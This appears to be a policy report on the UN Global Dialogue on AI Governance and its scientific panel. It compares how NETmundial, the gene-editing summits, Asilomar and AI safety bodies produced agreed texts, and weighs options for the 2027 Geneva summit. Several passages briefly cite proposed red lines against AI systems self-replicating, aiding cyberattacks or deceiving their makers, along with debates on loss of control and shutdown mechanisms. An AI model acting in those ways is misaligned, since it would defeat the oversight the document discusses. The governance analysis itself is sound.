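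It is harder to establish who resisted. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, told the Assembly that the EU had consistently prioritised the panel's independence and the Dialogue's multistakeholder nature, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. This suggests the EU had little enthusiasm for a text written by states, though Denmark did not say so. The United States is the most likely candidate, but the evidence dates from a month after the adoption. At the Dialogue's launch in September 2025, the US representative rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI and was alone in pushing back, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. That doesn't show what American diplomats had asked for in July.

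The last weeks of the talks offer a better clue. On 17 July, the co-facilitators, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), called Revision 4 the "final draft" and gave governments until 1 pm the next day to object. The Assembly did not adopt that version, so at least one government presumably objected. Besides the change to paragraph 8, the main difference is that the adopted text restored two provisions on the scientific panel that Revision 4 had dropped, an instruction to consider states' nominations and a limit on members of the same nationality. The Group of 77 had listed participation in nominations among its priorities. The bloc seems to have regained some control over the panel and accepted a weaker outcome for the Dialogue, but this is an inference from the drafts, and no delegation seems to have described such a trade.

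Campaigners got a mixed result. Global Partners Digital had asked for a Dialogue that would "stay away from purely state negotiated outcomes". States will still seek the common understandings by themselves, and the endorsement clause, which was the only way for others to formally accept the result, has been removed.

### A summary first, then states alone

Each Dialogue lasts up to two days. The president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developing country and one from a developed country, who choose the main topics and draft the summary. Under the May 2025 plan, they would draft it "in consultation with member states and relevant stakeholders", as CADE puts it. That phrase was removed in June, so the summary is the co-chairs' own.

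The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs are then to hold the consultations among states. The result feeds into the review of the Global Digital Compact at the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens that September. The resolution doesn't give a date for the consultations or a rule for deciding when states have agreed.

This arrangement goes further than anything the Internet Governance Forum ever had, because the Dialogue has named officials with a task and somewhere to send the result. But companies and campaigners have no role once negotiations start.

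The arrangement may also be short-lived, because states can decide at the same review whether to continue the Dialogue. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants at a Brookings event in July 2026 understood the Dialogue's present mandate to cover only one more meeting. The co-chairs will therefore be asking governments to agree on substance shortly before those governments decide whether to keep the forum. That timing could encourage them to deliver something, or just as easily to settle for a paragraph that offends no one.

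### The scientific panel

The resolution also created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It has 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from the same country or employer. The Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. Both candidates and sitting members must disclose conflicts of interest.

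The panel summarises existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in one report a year, which it presents at the Dialogue. It can also issue shorter briefs. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The word "non-prescriptive" was added to the draft resolution in June, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*.

The United States had allowed the resolution to pass by consensus, but it strongly objected when the Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026. The Assembly approved them overwhelmingly, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa became co-chairs. Bengio also leads the scientific report that grew out of the AI summits.

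Their preliminary report reached the first Dialogue in July. Tanner and colleagues highlight its estimate that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. The report also warns that governments need evidence to act but may be too late if they wait for it to become clear. Bengio and Ressa nevertheless refused to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

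The refusal follows from the mandate, but someone still has to turn the panel's findings into a position that governments might accept. The resolution assigns that task to the Dialogue. Under paragraph 8, however, the co-chairs are to take into account the earlier summaries and other contributions, and the paragraph doesn't mention the panel. Its findings can still reach the consultations through the summary, if the co-chairs include them there, or a government can raise them.

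### Geneva, July 2026

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE counts more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) gives more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. One figure might include people who registered but did not attend, but neither source explains its count.

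The co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, had spent six months collecting views and received over 1,500 written submissions. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that civil society sent the largest share and that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

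States had also argued about the format. The Group of 77 (2026) wanted the Dialogue to have an intergovernmental foundation that would make states' priorities "central to its outcomes". In April it asked for more speaking time for governments and suggested presenting a summary when the Dialogue closed (Group of 77, 2026). The EU wanted a summary that reflected diverging as well as converging views, according to Digital Watch's *AI governance priorities outlined by EU at UN dialogue*.

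The summary came out on 8 September, two months after the meeting, and runs to 18 pages. In it, López and Tammsaar observe four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network reproduces:

- AI holds promise for development, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks and countries build capacity as well as gaining access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so they call for investment and cooperation.
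- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, must be considered throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to meet.

None of the four is about making advanced AI systems safe, although one of the Dialogue's four themes was "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". The order of the first two is close to what governments asked for in the consultations, but fairly different from what most other groups asked for.

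### Can anyone check a convergence?

Since nobody approved the summary, the co-chairs' word is the only direct support for these claims. But the UN has published many of the delegations' statements, along with machine-generated transcripts of sessions, so an outsider could check the claims. Two readers could independently mark each statement as supporting a claim, opposing it or not mentioning it, and publish the totals.

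It is hard to judge how much support a point has when many delegations don't mention it. Suppose that, of 163 delegations, 50 support a point, 3 oppose it and 110 don't mention it. Support is then 94 per cent among those who addressed the point and 31 per cent among all those present. Without misreporting the statements, a chair could call that convergence and a critic indifference. If the summary gave even rough numbers, readers could decide for themselves.

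In an analysis for EJIL: Talk!, Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns applied an informal version of this test to human rights. They found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the Geneva statement of the Group of 77 and China, and none to human rights in Japan's or Türkiye's. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights explicitly. Ayalew and colleagues conclude that the need for a global approach based on human rights "divides jurisdictions".

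That is weaker evidence against the co-chairs' third point than it seems. Uruguay's delegation, which delivered the statement of the Group of 77 (2026) in Geneva, spoke explicitly about human rights on its own behalf but didn't mention them on behalf of the group. A bloc's statement contains what its members could all accept, so an omission doesn't show that each of them objects. The bloc had also joined the consensus on the 2025 resolution, which lists human rights among the Dialogue's topics. And the co-chairs claim very little, since a government can accept the phrase "must be considered" without agreeing to protect anyone.

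This is a general problem with a chair's list of convergences, because vaguer claims are more likely to be true but less useful to the people who have to negotiate next. Any count of statements would probably support the first, second and fourth points, since delegations are unlikely to deny them.

A competing account is in some ways more useful than a count. Derechos Digitales' *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), which several civil society coalitions produced and endorsed, lists its own convergences and remaining gaps. It appeared on 27 July, six weeks before the official summary, so it could not have been copied from the co-chairs' text. A convergence found in both documents is more credible than one found only in the official summary. The timing also slightly weakens the argument that agreed texts are slow, because the coalitions had to agree with one another and still finished before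 the two ambassadors who co-chaired the dialogue, who needed nobody's consent for their summary.

### What states might agree on in 2027

Joris de Mooij of New York University, writing in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), thinks the months before the second Dialogue will decide whether broad participation turns into political understanding. The UN's advantage is that every country takes part on formally equal terms, but de Mooij also sees this universality as its greatest difficulty, because so many governments struggle to agree on anything beyond "the lowest common denominator". The protection of children stood out as a recurring theme in the summary.

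Komaitis (2026) is less hopeful in *The Internet Had a North Star*, and argues that governments increasingly agree that AI needs governing, but not on what governing it is for. The internet's builders shared the aim that any network should be able to connect to any other, and could argue about censorship and privacy while still working toward it. Komaitis also thinks the Dialogue avoided conflict by giving little attention to subjects such as surveillance, military uses and corporate power, and warns that those disputes will move to places with less public scrutiny.

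Komaitis is right about the disagreement but probably puts too much weight on a common purpose, since people can adopt the same practice for different reasons, as they do with the disclosure of software flaws. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) reports a similar proposal from Costa Rica for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. States would agree on common terms, comparable classes of risk, consistent documentation and incident reports that countries can exchange.

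Ayalew and colleagues think the most promising area is access to AI technology and the capacity to set conditions on that access. Nearly everyone at the Dialogue talked about access, and it suits the UN's work on development. Aneja and Gupta object to the underlying assumption that more access is always good. They would rather see mandatory disclosure and enforceable limits for frontier developers, which the Dialogue has no power to impose. Komaitis quotes Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights group WITNESS as saying that some major developers did not attend.

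The countries that lead in AI can also reach agreements outside the UN. The United States sent a working-level delegation to Geneva. Ten days earlier, it had hosted a summit in Washington where it and 34 other countries signed a joint statement on AI, so it evidently objects to the UN's role rather than to agreed texts as such. China supports the Dialogue but has also persuaded 29 countries to sign an agreement for a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters planned for Shanghai.

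If the co-chairs treat "agree" as requiring consensus, the United States can block the common understandings in 2027 with a single objection. The co-chairs could avoid that by reporting what most states accepted, but the result would be another summary issued on their own authority.

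## Can a forum publish agreed findings without state negotiation?

A forum can publish more than a chair's summary without handing the drafting to governments. Internet activists, geneticists and AI researchers have all published joint findings without asking states to approve every line. The number of people who accepted the wording ranged from fourteen to more than a hundred, and in one case nobody counted them.

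### Drafting in public at NETmundial

In 2013 Edward Snowden's disclosures revealed that the US National Security Agency had spied on the phone of Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff. Rousseff met the head of ICANN that October, and Brazil then announced a global meeting on internet governance, NETmundial, which took place in São Paulo on 23 and 24 April 2014. *Extracting lessons from NETmundial* (Brown, Esterhuysen and Betancourt, 2016) reconstructs how the organisers produced the meeting's text.

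Control of the draft passed between groups several times. An executive committee of Brazilian and foreign officials, business people, engineers, academics and campaigners wrote the first version from 188 submissions. It kept a paragraph only if its members agreed on it and thought the plenary would too. The committee never published these criteria, and in a later survey 47 per cent of respondents did not know who had written the draft. The public had a week to respond online and left 1,370 comments, which the committee had one day to consider.

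In São Paulo, participants queued at four microphones, one each for civil society, business, governments, and engineers and academics. Everyone got two minutes, and the chairs took remote speakers in turn with those in the room. After the day's sessions, small groups edited the text on a screen in a room that anyone could enter. Observers were supposed to keep quiet, but some drafters consulted them, which other participants resented.

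States did negotiate at the last stage, briefly and in front of observers. Just before the closing session, the draft went to a high-level committee of 27 people, including representatives of twelve governments. The United States got some text on mass surveillance deleted. ICANN got softer wording on separating its policy work from running the address system. France changed a passage on the liability of intermediaries, the companies that carry or host other people's content. Ermert (2014) prints both versions in *NETmundial Internet Governance Meeting Closes With Less Than "Rough Consensus"*. The draft called it "essential" to protect intermediaries, within the limits of the law, from liability for what their users do. In the final version, any limits on liability should promote economic growth and the free flow of information, and everyone should cooperate to deter illegal activity.

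The chair, Virgílio Almeida, then asked the audience to accept the document by acclamation, and people stood and cheered. The objectors spoke only afterwards. According to the transcript, NETmundial's *Closing Session* (2014), Russia complained that the committee had ignored all its suggestions, and proposed issuing a committee report instead. India said that a chairman's summary would have been the best outcome, and that its delegation had no mandate to accept recommendations it had only just seen. Cuba also had reservations. Niels ten Oever, speaking for several civil society groups, was disappointed by the weak language on surveillance and the absence of net neutrality, the principle that networks should treat all traffic alike.

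This was probably not rough consensus in the engineers' sense. On Resnick's account, the chair has to deal with objections before declaring a result, but Almeida called for applause first. The drafters handled net neutrality better. Participants at NETmundial (2014) recorded that views had diverged and listed the subject among four points for later discussion. But the secretariat ran out of time to insert the explanation before the closing session and added it the next day, so the audience acclaimed a document without it.

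Applause also doesn't record who supported the document. The American delegation reported support from "dozens of governments" in a statement published by NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications policy, but outsiders can't check which ones. Jeanette Hofmann, an academic who helped run the meeting, still thought that governments' endorsement gave the document almost official status, according to eco, a German internet industry association.

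One result was money for the Internet Governance Forum. Ermert reports that the head of Canada's domain registry had gathered a group willing to give it at least $100,000 a year. The text also set out ten principles for running internet governance, such as transparency and low barriers to entry, and these lasted longest. Brown and colleagues found that participants of every kind valued the process more than the document.

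Ten years later, Brazil built a second meeting, NETmundial+10 (2024), around those principles. A committee first asked the public open questions and how far it agreed with 15 statements, and received 154 contributions in two weeks. It wrote a draft, listened to five and a half hours of comments over two days, and prepared the final text. The participants reaffirmed the ten principles and added the *São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines* on how to run a consultation. The guidelines' last steps for organisers are to hold people to their commitments and to adapt the process as circumstances change.

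Procedure is a much easier subject to agree on than surveillance. CircleID's *NETmundial+10 Inspiration for Multistakeholder Digital Governance But Is It Enough* (2024) found apparently strong consensus on the value of multistakeholder approaches, but people who doubt that value had less reason to attend. Still, in December 2025 the UN General Assembly took note of the NETmundial+10 guidelines in the same resolution that made the Internet Governance Forum permanent. Taking note is about the weakest thing diplomats can do with a document, but Russia let the sentence pass, although it had said in 2014 that it would not consider implementing the principles from the first NETmundial meeting.

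### A committee that speaks for itself

The organisers of the human genome editing summits issued statements without seeking consent to them. Scientific academies from the United States, Britain and China held the first summit in Washington in December 2015. Its main subject was germline editing, which alters sperm, eggs or embryos so that the resulting children and their descendants inherit the change. The biologist David Baltimore, who chaired the organising committee, read out a statement at the close.

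The National Academies' statement *On Human Gene Editing* (2015) presents only the conclusions of the committee's members. They said any clinical use of germline editing would be "irresponsible" until scientists had resolved the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus" that the use was appropriate. They declined to call this a ban or a moratorium, according to Xconomy's *Gene Edit Summit Leaders Stop Shy Of Call To Ban Germline Changes*.

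Participants had no formal way to object. At the third summit, in London in 2023, they received the statement by email towards the end of the three days, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Dispatch from the Gene Editing Summit*. The Center is a campaign group critical of heritable editing, but the academies don't claim wider agreement either. In the National Academies' *Third International Summit on Human Genome Editing* (2023), the editors warn that their summary of the discussions does not represent the conclusions of the committee or the participants.

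This method is fast and produces clear sentences, but it also lets a few people change position without persuading anyone else. The second committee, which had fourteen members, still called clinical use irresponsible in the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), but added that it was time to define a "translational pathway" towards trials. It dropped broad societal consensus as a condition and asked instead for "attention to societal effects", which a researcher can satisfy much more easily. By 2023 the organisers had hardened the wording again, calling heritable editing "unacceptable at this time" and wanting a broad public debate before anyone went ahead, according to WNYC's *Ethical concerns temper optimism about gene-editing for human diseases*.

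The 2015 statement failed in the case that mattered most. In November 2018, as the second summit was about to open in Hong Kong, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. The 2015 committee had clearly opposed this, writing that researchers should not use edited embryos to establish a pregnancy, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences had co-hosted its meeting.

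He had never agreed to the statement, and those who issued it had no way of seeing what went on in a clinic. Concern for reputation doesn't explain his conduct well either. People avoid a breach when they expect to lose standing once others notice it, but He publicised the births himself and seems to have expected admiration. A public standard can't deter someone who misjudges the penalty as badly as he did.

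The statement was more useful after the procedure had taken place. The 2018 committee could say within days that the procedure "failed to conform with international norms" because an earlier committee had written down such a norm. The punishment came from the state, when a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui in 2019 to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

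No one can say whether the statement stopped anyone else. Some clinics may have held back because of it, but the 2015 committee pointed out that many countries already banned the practice. The committee also asked the academies to create a permanent international forum. Their presidents welcomed the call the same day, according to the Royal Society's *International Gene Editing Summit* (2015), but three years later the next committee was still asking for one.

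### Asilomar, from one statement to twenty-seven

The genome summits were modelled on a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where about 150 scientists discussed recombinant DNA, then a new technique for joining genes from different organisms. Leading biologists, including Baltimore, had called the year before for a pause in the riskiest experiments, and laboratories had largely respected it. At Asilomar a small committee drafted a statement overnight, and few participants voted against it on the last morning.

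The 1975 statement matched the strictness of laboratory precautions to the estimated danger of each kind of experiment, and advised against some experiments altogether. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines in 1976. Smyth and Pavlovich, in *Innovation and biotechnology*, credit the quality of the guidelines to the presence of the people who had done the experiments. The agency also paid for much of the research, so a laboratory that ignored the guidelines could lose its funding. He Jiankui had no comparable reason to worry about the 2015 statement.

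Fifty years later, some 300 people from six continents returned to Asilomar for four days, according to *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* in the Los Angeles Review of Books. They discussed biological weapons, AI in biology, cells built from scratch and the release of engineered organisms. The organisers did not attempt a single statement covering all these topics. Instead, participants wrote "entreaties" in groups, revised them after the meeting and decided which to sign. Each entreaty needed at least 30 named authors or endorsers, according to *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* in Rice Magazine.

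Twenty-seven entreaties had been released by 13 June 2025, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* (2025). They cover much more than laboratory rules. For example, in *On Trust*, Kong (2025) reflects on how the participants formed a temporary community at a time of political and ecological uncertainty.

Participants can dissent easily under this procedure, either by leaving an entreaty unsigned or by finding 29 allies and publishing the opposite view. But 30 people were only a tenth of those present, so the other 270 may have been indifferent or opposed to an entreaty, and two contradictory entreaties could both qualify. A regulator who wants to know what the meeting concluded would have to read all 27 and compare the signatures. Rice offers the collection as a reference for scholars, policymakers and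 the public, a far more modest aim than telling laboratories what precautions to take.

### What AI scientists have signed

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together small groups of senior scientists, mostly from China and Western countries, for a few days. Those who agree with the final statement sign it by name. In Beijing in March 2024, the signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. They proposed "red lines" for AI development, including that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Others would bar systems from helping with weapons of mass destruction, autonomously carrying out cyber attacks that cause serious harm, or deceiving their own makers.

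These prohibitions are more definite than anything governments endorsed at the AI summits. The nearest official text is the Seoul ministerial statement, issued two months later, in which ministers recognised such behaviour only as a possible risk. But a few scientists can agree on prohibitions because they don't have to enforce them. They needed governments and developers for that, and further meetings in Venice and Shanghai were largely about how states might verify that AI systems are safe and under control.

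The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, published in May 2025, involved a broader group and covered a less contentious subject. Its editors circulated a draft based on existing work, mainly the International AI Safety Report, and revised it using written comments and discussion at a conference in Singapore that April. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and researchers from Chinese universities. The document divides research problems into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and keeping control of systems once they are in use.

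The editors looked for points of broad agreement, so a participant who objected could get a passage changed but could not veto the whole text. Few had reason to object strongly, because listing a topic as a research priority doesn't require anyone to stop doing anything, and rival companies can all gain from better ways of testing models. In terms of the two-developer games, the text mostly addresses a coordination problem. Funders can start using it without anyone's permission, although a funder who picks a project from the list might have funded it anyway.

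### Who has the last word in a scientific report

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, took about 14 months from its announcement at Bletchley to its first full edition in January 2025. Around 100 experts contributed. Thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated members of a panel that commented on drafts, but the chair and the writers decided the final text.

The writers are supposed to say when experts disagree. On loss of control over AI, the first full edition reported that some experts considered it implausible, some likely, and others fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. A minister who reads the report learns that experts disagree and roughly what their positions are. The minister would struggle to learn either from the Bletchley Declaration, because its wording on control is vague.

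Panel members can also disagree with the report itself. In the interim edition of May 2024, the Irish member objected that the language might suggest that humanity's outlook was bleak whatever anyone did. The report included the objection and was published anyway.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments much more control over its summaries for policymakers. Scientists write the draft, and then delegates of the panel's 195 member governments must approve each line by consensus. The authors are in the room and can reject changes that contradict the underlying chapters. Governments accept those chapters as a whole, without editing the sentences.

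The results of line-by-line approval depend heavily on the subject. In Berlin in April 2014, governments cut almost three quarters of the summary's text on international cooperation, according to Robert Stavins, an economist who had helped lead the chapter behind it. Stavins complained in an open letter that delegates would approve only wording that made no government uncomfortable. Yet in 2021 governments, including those of major oil exporters, approved the statement that it is "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. Line-by-line approval seems to do the most damage when scientists are assessing governments' own actions, though two examples are too few to be sure.

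Despite its drawbacks, government approval gives the climate panel an authority that Bengio's report lacks. A government that has approved a sentence word by word can't easily dismiss it later as the opinion of some academics. The UN's new scientific panel on AI has an intermediate level of authority, since the General Assembly appoints its members but doesn't edit their findings.

| Text | Speed | Precision | What a dissenter can do | Whose agreement it shows |
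|---|---|---|---|---|
| NETmundial, 2014 | Ten weeks from the call for submissions | Clear principles, weak on surveillance | Object aloud, after the applause | Uncertain, since nobody signed |
| Genome editing statements | Ready by the end of a three-day summit | A rule that outsiders can apply | Complain elsewhere | The organising committee |
| Asilomar entreaties, 2025 | Under four months | Varies | Refuse to sign, or publish a rival text with 29 others | At least 30 named people each |
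| International Dialogues on AI Safety | A few days | Names forbidden behaviour | Refuse to sign | The signatories |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Twelve days from conference to publication | A detailed list of research topics | Ask for changes to the draft | Contributors, in broad terms |
| International AI Safety Report | About 14 months for the first full edition | Sets out the evidence and the range of opinion | Have the disagreement printed | The chair and writers |
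| Climate panel summaries | Years of assessment, then a week or more of approval | States how confident scientists are in each finding | Block a line, if a government | The governments present, with the authors |

The texts produced most quickly mostly represent the fewest people. Precision doesn't follow the same pattern, since the climate panel has the most demanding approval process and still makes exact statements about physical science. The AI report and the entreaties handle dissent best. The report describes the disagreement in one place, while readers of the entreaties have to reconstruct it.

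### Did the experts agree because someone chose them?

In a field where 300 of the 1,000 researchers think a certain risk is serious, a host who invites 100 of its researchers at random can expect about 30 who hold that view. If the host instead invites 90 who hold it and ten who don't, a statement calling the risk serious will get 90 per cent support because of who was invited, even though every signature is sincere.

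This objection applies with some force to the International Dialogues, whose participants are mostly scientists already worried about extreme risks. Their statements therefore don't show how common that worry is in either China or the West. The statements are still informative because they show that scientists from rival powers can describe the danger in the same words, which inviting worried scientists did not guarantee.

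Who is selected can also determine what people discuss. The molecular biologists at Asilomar in 1975 agreed on laboratory safety and mostly left aside whether anyone should re-engineer living things. According to the campaign site Inf'OGM, the biologist Robert Sinsheimer complained that year that the meeting had not explicitly considered the broader social and ethical implications. The historian Charles Weiner wrote that the focus was "on the means, not the ends", as quoted by another campaign site, GMWatch (2025).

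The organisers in 2025 invited a wider range of people and took up wider questions. Even so, before the meeting ended, 49 organisations and 41 individuals had signed an open statement challenging the democratic legitimacy of any conclusions it might reach, according to the Center for Genetics and Society (2025). No entreaties had been published by then, so the signatories could not have been objecting to their content.

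Opening a forum to more participants limits states' influence less than one might expect. Almost anyone could apply to attend NETmundial, but somebody still chose the drafters, and only 27 per cent of survey respondents thought the different groups were equally represented among them. In a computer comparison of the final text with the submissions, governments' contributions were the closest to it and academics' the furthest away. Similar wording doesn't prove influence, but the result gives little reason to think that the open process cancelled out the power of states.

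Letting parties with different interests nominate the experts, as with the AI report, makes it harder for one host to choose only experts who share its views. Printing dissent gives readers some evidence that the selection did not exclude all the critics. The organisers could also send the finished claims to a random sample of researchers they had not invited and publish how many accepted each one. This test would take little effort, but none of these bodies seems to have made it routine.

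## What should a forum on frontier AI publish?

Between September and early December 2026, heads of government, company executives and King Charles III launched four texts on controlling advanced AI. The hosts of the Geneva summit in June 2027 have to work out what another text would add. Some features of frontier AI make that harder than it was for internet governance or gene editing.

### What is different about frontier AI

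A few companies in two countries do most of the work on frontier AI. Tanner and colleagues cite the UN's scientific panel, which found that the US has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 per cent. If every other government signed and perfectly enforced a pledge on the machines in its territory, the pledge would cover about a tenth of that computing power.

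Much of the evidence is confidential. Under a US executive order of June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the US government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, and officials decide in a classified process which models qualify. Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) also depends on developers' goodwill. Anthropic reportedly withheld its latest model from the institute (The Business Times, *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*). In November the British MP Liam Byrne complained to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence (transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). Companies may have good reasons to redact such reports, since their rivals read them too. But most delegates at a summit would be negotiating over risks without having seen the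 evidence for them.

The systems also change a great deal between meetings. The UN panel estimated that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle has been doubling every four to seven months. If that continues, agents at the time of the Geneva summit will handle tasks five to sixteen times as long as they did when governments met in New Delhi.

Finally, the promises that matter most are becoming the hardest to check. Outsiders can test a model that is on sale, but not one that a company is still training or uses only internally. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

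### Four texts in eleven weeks

The presidents and prime ministers who signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September wanted testing before release to be mandatory and reports of serious incidents to be shared. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Finland and Norway led the effort, and 22 political leaders endorsed it. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list of endorsers.

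The White House Accord followed eight days later. Then, on 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris, separate from the statement of the 2025 summit there. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists Britain, France, Japan and Canada among the governments, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies. Governments and companies signed the same document this time, rather than separate ones as they had at Seoul. Developers also committed to mechanisms that can shut a model down even during training and internal use.

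That makes it the most interesting precedent for Geneva, but the United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI did not sign it, and none of its commitments has a date.

The most recent text is the Dumfries House Principles for AI, launched at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. Executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended the launch. The principles have industry backing and are not meant to shape regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). One principle is that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms".

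### What Switzerland has said about Geneva

Swiss officials have not said publicly whether the 2027 Geneva AI summit will end with a declaration. In February 2026 President Guy Parmelin said it would concentrate on international law and on building commonly accepted global rules, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. Those aims suggest an agreed text, but Ambassador Thomas Schneider was more cautious the next day. In *From New Delhi to Geneva* (2026), he said that Switzerland had not yet decided on a focus and would be only a facilitator, looking for areas where others were willing to make progress and then working on "pragmatic and workable steps".

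Schneider doubts that any single instrument can govern AI. He compares AI to the engine, which people govern through thousands of technical, legal and social norms that they are still adjusting after 200 years. But he led the talks among 55 countries on the Council of Europe's AI convention, so Switzerland could negotiate a text if it wanted one.

By the summer the emphasis had moved to process. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister who opened the AI for Good summit in July, said Switzerland wanted to establish stable and effective processes for international dialogue, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). He also wanted those processes to be "genuinely multi-stakeholder", according to SWI swissinfo.ch's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). The Federal Council, Switzerland's government,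 has appointed the physicist Fabiola Gianotti as its delegate for the summit. In an August notice, the Swiss Federal Office of Communications said her job includes providing impetus for "potential initiatives and outcomes", a phrase too vague to show what is planned. A month before the New Delhi summit, the EU was still only preparing to discuss India's declaration, so Switzerland's silence about a declaration in December doesn't rule one out.

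### Tools, a register and a smaller table

The Swiss consultation is the best guide to what people near the organisers want, but it was small. ICT4Peace's *Publication of the Report on the first Pre-event* (2026) reports 40 workshop participants and another 55 written submissions. The organisers warn that the result isn't statistically representative. Some contributors asked for reusable tools and "not declarations alone", and thought Switzerland should stand out by offering "proof of implementation". GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace Foundation conclude that Geneva should be a platform for a few practical deliverables, not a universal treaty process.

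However, frontier AI was not their main concern. The two subjects that stood out were trusted and sovereign digital infrastructure, and the effects of AI on security, humanitarian law and human rights. A toolkit that helps a small firm adopt AI safely may be valuable, but it won't affect how a leading developer trains its next model.

In an Oxford Martin memo, Velasco and colleagues propose addressing that problem by splitting the summit into two tracks. One would cover the governance of advanced AI and admit countries by criteria such as their AI capabilities or their jurisdiction over leading developers. The leading AI companies would also take part, or observe if only states could be members. In the other track, a broader group would discuss public benefits. Past, present and future hosts would plan the agenda together, and a small permanent team would carry knowledge from one summit to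 the next.

The design suits an industry concentrated in a few companies. One weakness is that it lets developers join discussions of the rules for them. Two of the memo's co-authors work at Google DeepMind, though according to the memo, its authors don't necessarily agree with every recommendation. The bigger weakness is that each host would keep final authority over its summit's deliverables. Under that arrangement, the series has already lost its language on catastrophic harm, and a shared agenda would not stop the next host from starting a new draft.

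A forum on frontier AI might publish a register of commitments. Participants in the Global Network Initiative workshop wanted each entry to have an owner and a timeline, with reviews between summits and some independent monitoring. They mentioned two models: the traffic-light tracking used for the UN's reviews of states' human rights records, and the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, which covers oil, gas and mining. Some would have liked annual reviews with formal procedures but thought a simple tracker more achievable.

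The Paris Declaration's promise about shutdown mechanisms shows what a register would add. Its entry could list OpenAI as the owner, and the action is reasonably clear, but the columns for the deadline and the evidence of completion would be blank. A host who asked signatories to fill in both columns before the ceremony would quickly learn which promises were serious. Someone has to keep the register after the event, and the memo's permanent team would be an obvious candidate.

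Some people outside government still want agreed texts. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) reports that 180 people met in Geneva in July, the day after the UN's Global Dialogue ended, and that those in one session pressed for agreed red lines and for developers to have obligations on controllability. Only 17 of the 180 came from industry, so the meeting could show demand for red lines but offer little evidence of whether developers would accept them.

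### The Manchester Compact

Britain is preparing a separate text through the G20. On 30 November Burnham told MPs that he would use the UK's 2027 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out its four proposed guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should have confidence that AI is a force for good.

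Leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). That is five months after Geneva and a year after Burnham's announcement. *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Burnham himself warned that waiting so long would be too slow. The AI Security Institute is therefore due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami this month.

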